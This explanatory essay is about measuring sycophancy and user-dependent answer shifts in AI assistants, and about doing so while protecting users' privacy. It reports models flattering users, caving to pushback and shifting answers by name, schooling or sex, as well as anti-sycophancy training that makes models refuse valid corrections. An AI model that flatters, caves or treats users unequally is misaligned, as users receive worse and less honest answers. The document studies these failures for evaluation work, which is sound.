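An "are you sure?" test that counts only right answers turning wrong gives a perfect score to a model that never changes its answers. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right. When a user objects, it changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 30% of its wrong answers. It loses 4 points of accuracy and gains 6, so the objections help overall, but the test would record only the loss.

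*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that reply length affects the results of sycophancy tests. When a model could not finish its reasoning, caving in and correcting itself behaved like a single tendency to change the answer. The two became distinct when the model had enough room to reason, and self-correction became the larger effect. The paper recommends allowing full replies and reporting both rates.

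Efforts to reduce sycophancy can also make models too reluctant to accept what users say. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that making a model resist unsupported pressure often makes it less responsive to real evidence. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) examines 1,000 cases in which a model answered wrongly and the user then tentatively suggested the right answer. Three models trained with the paper's own method, which aims to avoid this problem, still accepted only 65% to 80% of these corrections.

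### Shifts that involve no agreement

Sycophancy tests need an opinion, a claim or a piece of work for the model to agree with or praise. Suppose an assistant gives the correct drug dose in 95% of its answers to university graduates and 85% of its answers to people who left school at 16. If the users don't suggest a dose, the assistant has nothing to agree with, and a sycophancy test would miss the gap. With equal numbers in each group, ρ would be about 3%, more than a typical interviewer effect.

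Several of the shifts in earlier experiments were of this kind. Some older models answered less accurately when given biographies that suggested little schooling. Claude treated borderline requests as more suspect when they came with certain names. ChatGPT and Gemini recommended different haircuts to men and women.

A sycophancy rate can make the worse-treated group look better off. Suppose an assistant fails to challenge 10% of men's false claims about engineering but only 5% of women's. By this measure, it is less sycophantic toward women. But if it also wrongly disputes 20% of women's true claims and 5% of men's, it is just more likely to dispute what women say, whether it is true or false. To detect this, a test needs true claims as well as false ones, and a separate score for unwarranted disagreement.

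### An assistant that flatters everyone

Comparing users has the opposite weakness. Suppose two assistants score poems from 1 to 10, and a panel of editors has already agreed on a fair score for each poem. The first assistant adds 3 points to everyone's score. The second adds 2 points for half its users and takes 2 points off for the rest. Ignoring noise and differences between poems, each assistant's error has two parts:

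average squared error = (average error)² + V(user)

For the first assistant, this is 3² + 0 = 9, and for the second it is 0² + 4 = 4. The first assistant's scores are further from the editors', but a test that measured only user variance would miss its overpraise. Replay would miss it too, because the assistant's stateless answers would be just as generous. A test that measured only average overpraise would miss the second assistant's variation between users. Measuring both problems requires a fair score for each poem and several users.

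The same problem arises when researchers vary the wording instead of the user. Huang and colleagues label each answer 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if it is not, then average the difference between labels over every pair of wordings. If k of the eight answers are sycophantic, the sensitivity score is:

k(8 − k) / 28

This measure is 0.57 when half the answers are sycophantic, but 0 when all or none are. For 0s and 1s, it is exactly twice the sample variance of the eight labels, and like any variance, it can't distinguish all 1s from all 0s. Huang and colleagues therefore also report how often each model is sycophantic when the wording is neutral. On open-ended requests for advice, Llama-3.1-8B gave sycophantic answers to 67% of the neutral versions, but its sensitivity score was only 0.12.

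### Sycophancy in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy rates from real use. The company's researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, leaving about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. The researchers used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude pushed back when appropriate, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly.

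| Conversations | Share with sycophantic behavior |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
| User pushed back | 18% |
| User did not push back | 9% |

Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones. Because the sample is large, the overall rate has a margin of error of only about 0.3 percentage points, not counting the classifier's mistakes.

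One conversation per user, however, isn't enough to show whether the rate differs between users. Every user might have a 9% chance of getting sycophantic answers in any conversation, or 9% of users might always get them while the rest never do. Both possibilities would produce the same sample.

A second conversation from each user would tell them apart. If p is the overall rate, the chance that both of a user's conversations are sycophantic is:

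P(both) = p² + V(user)

If every user has the same 9% chance of getting a sycophantic answer in each conversation, about 0.8% of users will get one in both of two conversations. If 9% of users always get sycophantic answers, that share is 9%. With two conversations from each of 38,000 users, the standard error of ρ, the correlation between a user's two conversations, would be about 0.5 percentage points, so a ρ of 2% would be detectable. The researcher would still have to account for topic.

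Sycophancy was more common in conversations with pushback (18%) than in those without it (9%), but this does not establish that pushback causes sycophancy. The higher rate of pushback in relationship conversations explains little of the gap. People pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. If pushback had no effect, this difference in pushback rates would produce a sycophancy gap of only about one point.

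Conversation length could matter much more. Suppose each of Claude's answers has a 2% chance of being sycophantic, whatever the user does. A conversation with five answers would have a 10% chance of containing at least one sycophantic answer, and one with ten answers would have an 18% chance. If people who push back have conversations twice as long, length alone could explain nearly the whole gap.

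The link between pushback and sycophancy also comes partly from how sycophancy is defined. One of the classifier's criteria is whether Claude keeps its position when challenged, and Claude can fail this only if somebody challenges it. People who push back may also differ from those who don't, for example by giving a more one-sided account from the start. Because the classifier graded whole conversations, some sycophantic answers may have come before the pushback.

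Anthropic compared models with a more controlled method. It took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, gave part of each to a new model and graded the new model's next answer. Claude Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6. A similar method, proposed here, could measure the effect of pushback. The researcher would stop each conversation at a chosen point, then continue it many times, with an objection in half the runs and a neutral follow-up question in the others.

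### Profiles that match the question

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, published by researchers at Meta in October 2026, separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. Its grader works in three steps:

1. Label the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable.
2. Place the model's answer in one of seven categories, from strong challenge to explicit validation.
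3. Count the answer as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

For example, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the model replies that the science is complex and still debated. This counts as inappropriate agreement because the answer does not challenge the false premise, even though it never says the user is right. Agreeing with a true claim does not count. The grader matched the majority of three researchers' labels on 92% of 299 answers.

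The researchers wrote each test message to draw agreement from a particular invented user, then varied what 14 models received before it. The average rate of inappropriate agreement changed as follows:

| Text before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| A very different user's profile | +0.35 (not significant) |
| A long conversation with the same user | +1.7 |
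| A long conversation with a very different user | +2.2 |
| A long series of maths, science and coding questions | −1.5 |

The effect of the matching profile ranged from +0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to +21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. It was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

In the crossed model, the difference between the effects of matched and mismatched profiles is a user-by-question interaction. A user's own profile raised agreement, but someone else's didn't have a similar effect, so the increase depended on the combination of a user and a message written for that user. The average for mismatched profiles could still hide increases for some users and decreases for others, and the paper doesn't report a variance component for users. The conversations raised agreement by similar amounts whoever the user was, so most of that increase would cancel out when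 comparing users.

This is a problem for replay with randomly assigned identities, because with 953 invented users, a random profile would almost never match the message. The replay might therefore find an average increase close to zero, even though in ordinary use people ask questions connected to their own lives. Including the context of each message's real author would solve this, because the researcher could then compare it with randomly chosen contexts and with no context.

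The 38-user history study seems to conflict with this result. Its memory profiles greatly increased agreement in some models even though the scenarios were the same for everyone, but those profiles came with instructions to personalise the answers. The Meta study probably overstates the effect of matching in real use, as its authors acknowledge, because its messages were deliberately relevant to the invented users.

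### What the memory benchmarks add

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with stored memories about invented users. The median model failed on 53% of items testing whether irrelevant memories affected its answers, and on about 97% of items testing sycophancy. Both tests were demanding because the researchers used an automated search to find items that made models fail, and counted an item as failed if any of three answers was bad. Under that three-answer rule, a 53% failure rate is compatible with a rate as low as 22% for single answers.

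Randomly swapping the memories between items reduced failures from irrelevant memories by a factor of 2 to 12. This again suggests that memories and questions interact, since the harm depended on how they were paired. A sycophancy test would miss many of these failures, because a model can bring a user's schooling into a medical answer without agreeing with anything.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond when software condenses a conversation into short memories. They tested whether models that normally answered correctly would adopt a mistaken view expressed by the user in an invented conversation. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 adopted the mistaken view 5.7% of the time when given the full conversation and 41.2% of the time when given memories from one commercial system. Repeating the questions without any context gave a rate of 1.0%, so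 chance explains very little of the increase.

This seems to be partly because memories can keep the user's claim but leave out the assistant's objections. With the same memory system, the rate was much lower when the user had accepted the correction during the conversation. Memories of correct views also helped models, which switched to the right answer on 72% to 87% of the moral questions they had first answered wrongly.

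*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) scored irrelevance and repetition as well as sycophancy, using 1,700 items based on 20 users. Adding memory lowered the models' overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Repetition is especially relevant to variance measures because an assistant that keeps returning to the same few facts about each person makes its answers to any one user more alike, which can raise ρ even if the assistant doesn't agree with any user. With one memory system, the average similarity between GPT-4o-mini's answers to related questions rose from 0.28 to 0.46.

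### Human and automated scoring

Batzner and colleagues argue that researchers who claim to have found sycophancy should measure how people perceive the answers. The word describes an attempt to win human approval, but none of the studies Batzner and colleagues reviewed explicitly measured whether people found the answers sycophantic. Without such evidence, they recommend narrower terms such as "agreeableness bias".

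This objection is weak when a test measures whether a right answer became wrong, because that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. It is stronger for advice and praise, where the boundary between support and flattery depends partly on perception. Huang and colleagues found that their judge often disagreed with people about answers that expressed empathy without clearly endorsing the user's view. *FIGS* (2026) deals with this by scoring sycophancy and appropriate emotional support separately.

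*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello et al., 2026) presents a questionnaire, developed from the ratings of 877 people, that measures uncritical agreement, excessive eagerness to please, and excitement. In one study, people rated chatbots instructed to be agreeable 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than chatbots instructed to challenge the user. The difference was 4.5 to 5.1 standard deviations when three language models rated a larger set of similar conversations.

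The models' ratings differed from people's in more than precision. On a five-point scale, people rated the agreeable chatbots 0.4 points higher for excitement, while GPT-4 rated them 2.2 points higher. A researcher using GPT-4 would conclude that the two kinds of chatbot differed greatly in excitement, although people saw little difference.

Other comparisons support automated scoring to varying degrees. In *FIGS*, the automated judge's agreement with human labels was 0.75, where 1 is perfect, while agreement between people was 0.60. The judge's agreement with human labels fell to 0.63 on new examples. Conlon and Schwardmann report that human and automated ratings correlated strongly. But in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human and automated ratings of how deferential individual answers were correlated at only 0.14. Agreement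 was much higher when the researchers averaged each model's scores, so an automated judge may be adequate for comparing models but too unreliable for rating individual answers.

A published rate such as 9% also depends heavily on the judge. *Pander Score* (2026) found that two judges ranked models consistently, but one gave scores 6 to 34 points higher on one measure. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), GPT-5 Mini agreed with people more closely when it judged its own relationship advice than when it judged Gemini 3 Flash's.

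An automated judge is the only practical way to score the tens of thousands of answers that a variance estimate may need, but people should check a sample of its scores. If the study compares groups of users, the sample should include enough answers from each group to test whether the judge is equally accurate for all of them. Suppose people rate 200 answers to younger users and 200 to older users, and the difference between the judge's score and the human score has a standard deviation of 1 point. The gap between the two groups' average differences would have a standard error of 0.1 points, so the researcher could detect a judge that favored one group by 0.3 points.

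## What can be measured without exposing users

A researcher can measure user-conditioned shift without learning anyone's name, but the different estimates need different amounts of personal data:

| Estimate | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Average rate, such as a sycophancy rate | One scored answer per user |
| User variance component | Two or more scored answers from many users, and a pseudonym that links them |
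| Gap between groups | Scored answers, and a trait such as age group for each user |
| Context effect from a replay | The prompt, the user context and access to the model |
| One particular user's effect | Many scored answers from that person |

A pseudonym is a random code that replaces the account name. The variance calculation uses pseudonyms only to group scores by account, so it needs no text once a judge model has scored the answers. A replay needs the most sensitive material, because a saved context may mention illnesses, relatives and an employer.

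### Why linked conversations can identify people

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to analyze conversations with Claude, and reports that about 10% of raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. If each conversation had an independent 10% chance of containing such information, someone with 50 conversations would have a 99.5% chance of at least one that did. The real figure is lower because some people reveal such details often and others never do. But if all 50 conversations carry the same pseudonym, one that identifies the user also reveals who wrote the other 49.

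Several conversations together can also identify someone even when no single one does. Suppose a user says in one conversation that they live in a town of 20,000 people, in another that they have a job held by one person in 200, and in a third that they have twins, as one person in 50 does. If these facts are unrelated, only about two people in the town fit all three.

Search logs have exposed users even after their names were removed. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon traced one number to a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, using only her searches.

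Language models make it cheaper to infer traits from text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess traits such as location, income and sex. Its first guess matched the labels assigned by human readers about 85% of the time. The figure covers only traits that people could also infer from the comments, so it doesn't apply to every user.

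A company that lacks data on users' traits could guess them to compare groups, but guessing would itself intrude on users' privacy, and wrong guesses would make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. With two groups of equal size and guesses that are right 85% of the time in both, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7.

### How companies analyze chats without reading them

In OpenAI's study of names, Eloundou and colleagues divided the chats by who was allowed to see them. People designed and checked the method on public chats from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The researchers removed personal details from the private chats, and then only a language model analyzed them. It returned statistics and short phrases such as "uses simpler language".

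The model produced those phrases by comparing batches of answers to two groups and listing ways they might differ. It then merged similar suggestions and checked a large set of answers for each remaining feature. The researchers kept the features that were significantly more common in one group's answers. They never needed to link a user's conversations, because they used each first message on its own and invented the names.

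People could check the judge only on public chats, and its accuracy there may not carry over to private ones. Anthropic encountered this problem in 2026, when outside researchers used WildChat to test their questions for an automated analysis. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on conversations with Claude, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. For its study of personal guidance, Anthropic also checked a small number of gradings by hand, using conversations that people had agreed to share through a feedback button.

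Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, summarises private conversations in several steps:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. An algorithm groups similar answers into clusters.
3. The system drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
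5. Another check by a model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested this on 5,000 conversations. The share with private information fell from about 10% to about 1.5% after the first step, and none of the final cluster descriptions contained any. A model also made these judgements, but it was right 98% of the time on a test set of 1,237 examples.

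Questions with fixed answers don't need clusters. For example, a researcher can ask whether Claude pushed back in each conversation, and the system counts the answers. This is more useful than clustering for measuring user-conditioned shift, which depends on scores rather than topics.

### What these methods remove

Minimum group sizes remove the cases in which a few people get very different answers. If a cluster must have 50 users, a serious problem that affects 30 people will not get its own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, even when a single case could matter a great deal.

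Researchers can still count rare behavior that they define in advance. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 250,000 conversations, that requests violating its election rules made up about 0.002%. If the sample covered all kinds of conversation, this is about five requests, and the true rate could be roughly 0.0006% to 0.005%. A percentage this small is safe to publish but far too imprecise to compare groups of users.

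Studies often also remove the links between a user's conversations. Anthropic's guidance study, for example, kept only one conversation per user and dropped about 361,000 others from people already in the sample. A researcher would have needed those repeat conversations to estimate a user variance component.

The obstacle is policy rather than technology. Clio already counts the accounts in each cluster, and when Anthropic uses it to investigate abuse, a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. For research, Anthropic promises to look only at broad patterns and never at a specific person's behavior. A variance component would not describe any individual, but calculating it requires comparing each person's scores with one another, so Anthropic would have to decide whether its promise allows that.

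Withholding categories below a minimum size doesn't always hide their counts. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the system withholds the last category, anyone can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

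Researchers disagree about how safe the published descriptions are. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report in *CLIOPATRA* that an attack on their own copy of Clio recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the invented medical chats they targeted. Anthropic considers such attacks impractical against the real system. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from data it was about to publish, and they could not. The two results are compatible because the specialists examined one set of data and did not try this attack. Together they suggest that the risk is low in practice, but that nobody can state an upper limit for it.

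### Differential privacy for whole users

Differential privacy limits how much changing one record in the data can change the probability of any published result. The limit is a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number the company chooses. The factor is about 2.7 with ε = 1 and about 1.1 with ε = 0.1. The company enforces this limit by adding random noise to its results.

The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. In the user-level version, which Rameshwar and Tandon (2025), in *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, use, all of a person's data may change at once. The noise then has a standard deviation of:

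√2 × (the most that one user can change the result) / ε

Suppose a company publishes a refusal rate based on one conversation from each of N users. One person can change this rate by at most 1/N. If the true rate is 10%, the errors in percentage points are:

| Users | Privacy noise, ε = 1 | Privacy noise, ε = 0.1 | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.14 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 28 | 4.2 |
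| 1 | 141 | 1,414 | 30 |

With 10,000 users, the privacy noise is smaller than the sampling error even at the stricter setting, but with 50 users that setting makes the result useless. The last row shows why a company can't release individual user effects this way. Each effect depends entirely on one user's data, which the guarantee is meant to hide. More conversations would not help, because 200 conversations from one person would reduce the sampling error to about 2 points but leave the privacy noise at 141.

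The variance of the user effects, by contrast, describes the whole population. Anthropic could score two conversations from each of the 38,000 users in its guidance study, then calculate V(user) from the overall sycophancy rate, 9%, and the share of users who got sycophantic answers in both conversations. Both rates are averages over users, so one person can change either by at most 1/38,000. If the company divided ε = 1 equally between them, the noise in ρ would have a standard deviation of about 0.09 percentage points. The sampling error is about 0.5 points, so the company could protect every user with almost no loss of precision.

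A replay could work similarly. With 1,000 contexts and 40,000 answers, each context appears in about 40 answers. If the company fixes that number at 40, one person's context can move an average rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, and with ε = 1 the noise is about 0.14 points. This protects the people whose contexts the company uses. The people who wrote the messages also need protection, but each of them affects only a few answers.

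Each additional result uses part of the same privacy budget. If a company publishes 100 rates for the same 5,000 users with a total ε of 1, each rate gets an ε of 0.01, and the noise in each rises from 0.03 percentage points to 2.8. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which comparisons matter most.

### Limiting heavy users

*Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (Liu, 2022) explains that when users have different numbers of conversations, the amount of noise depends on the user who has the most. Suppose 10,000 people have 100,000 conversations in total, and one person has 5,000 of those conversations. That person could change the average over all conversations by 5 points, so the noise at ε = 1 would be about 7 points.

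The company can solve this problem by capping each user at 20 conversations. If 80,000 conversations remain, one person can change the average by at most 0.025 percentage points, and the noise falls to 0.035 points. However, the average then leaves out the conversations the company dropped. If the assistant refused 10% of the remaining requests and 20% of the dropped ones, the capped average would be 10%, while the true average would be 12%.

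Rameshwar and Tandon propose keeping all the conversations but moving heavy users' scores toward the middle of the scale. With ε = 1, the second most active user's conversation count sets the limit on how much any one user can affect the average. If that count is 1,000, the heaviest user's 0s become 0.4 and the 1s become 0.6, and the noise falls from 7 points to 1.4. They prove that this rule gives the smallest possible worst-case error among methods of its type, but it can do worse than a cap on conversations when outcomes are rare. For example, if the heaviest user's true refusal rate were 10%, the adjustment would raise the overall average by 1.6 points.

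A cap also suits estimating ρ, because very long individual histories add little to the estimate. It would still leave out what happens to people who use an assistant all day, so a company could publish a separate estimate for those users if there are enough of them.

### Protecting conversations is not the same as protecting users

Google has used differential privacy on real chatbot logs. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes its system, which resembles Clio, but a model chooses at most five keywords per conversation from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes each cluster's description from only the most common keywords. The privacy guarantee therefore doesn't depend on whether a model follows an instruction to leave out names.

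*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses …* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied the system to 2.1 million conversations with Google's Gemini. The total ε was at most 0.04, which is very strict, but it protected each conversation rather than each person. For someone with 50 conversations in the data, the limits add up to an ε of 2, so that person's data could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 7.4 instead of 1.04. This is still some protection, but ε values are comparable only if they protect the same unit.

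Fitting a multilevel model with differential privacy is harder than publishing an average with it. *Differentially Private Inference for Longitudinal Linear Regression* (2026) provides a method for estimating coefficients and confidence intervals while protecting all of a user's repeated records, including when users belong to two groups. The method relies on having many users and many records per user, which many chatbot logs lack.

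*Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026) considers models that estimate variance components only as a step toward averages for small areas. One of its options is to exempt the variance components from the privacy guarantee, since they probably reveal little about any individual. That exemption would make no sense for a study of user-conditioned shift, because the variance component is the result the company wants to publish.

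### Rules on sensitive traits

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, among other things. Exceptions include explicit consent and research under suitable EU or national law. Age and sex are not on the list, so a company can compare men and women more easily than racial groups.

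In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the article also covers data that reveal such traits indirectly. Guessing users' ethnicity from their names to test for bias would therefore probably need an exception too. Replaying messages with invented names avoids this problem because it doesn't require any real user's ethnicity, though the messages may still contain sensitive data.

Under an exception in Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, providers of high-risk AI systems may process data on sensitive traits when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and when other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so a general chatbot does not normally qualify. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader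 exception covering other AI systems and models. These rules have been under revision, so a company needs to check the text in force before relying on them.

The GDPR still covers a pseudonymized log if the company can connect the pseudonyms to accounts, but it exempts anonymous results. Anthropic's appendix uses three tests for anonymity from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board. They require that nobody be able to single out a person's record, match it to other data, or infer something specific about that person. A single value of ρ for 38,000 users should pass all three tests, while a log of linked conversations would usually fail the first.

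The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's privacy act treats data on ethnicity, religion and health as sensitive, and lets residents limit some uses of it. The act also counts as personal information any inferences a company draws to build a profile of someone. Aggregate data are exempt, so here too a company could more easily publish a variance component than the scores used to compute it.

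### What outsiders can use

The main public datasets differ in whether they link conversations from the same user. LMSYS-Chat-1M identifies conversations but not users, so it cannot be used to estimate user variance. WildChat includes hashed IP addresses, which are an unreliable substitute for accounts. PRISM gives each participant an ID and includes survey answers about their traits, but participants knew they were in a study, and most had only a few conversations.

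Donated histories are a better source for this purpose. Several chatbots let users download their conversations, and the GDPR gives people in the EU a right to a copy of their data. If ρ is around 0.02, about 400 donors with 50 conversations each would be enough to estimate the total share of variance between users with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. But people who donate their chats may differ from those who wouldn't, and the chats may contain details about friends and relatives who did not agree to share them. A download may also lack the instructions and memories that the product sent to the model, which are needed to replay the conversations faithfully.

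Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly EU users that the European Commission has designated. A chatbot that only answers people privately does not fit the definition of a platform well, because platforms spread users' content to the public. One that searches the web might count as a search engine, and an assistant inside a designated social network might also be covered. Even then, the company can object that access would endanger security or trade secrets. The United States has no federal equivalent.

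Researchers therefore depend largely on what companies offer. In 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The teams received only categories and percentages. Anthropic reviewed every cluster first and changed or removed clusters that accounted for less than 5% of the conversations in each study. The teams were free to publish unwelcome findings.

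The programme does not yet support research on how answers vary between users, because its outputs don't link conversations and each study draws a new sample. Anthropic says in its appendix that it would revisit its privacy analysis if it ever followed the same users over time. Researchers could estimate ρ without such tracking. Anthropic could draw two conversations per account within one sample, have a model score them, and give the researchers only the overall rate and the share of accounts with the behavior in both conversations, each with noise added.

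Interviews could supply user traits that are missing from logs. Anthropic tells participants in its interview studies that it may combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude. With participants' explicit consent, researchers could use a similar arrangement to compare the answers that different groups receive, without guessing who belongs to which group.
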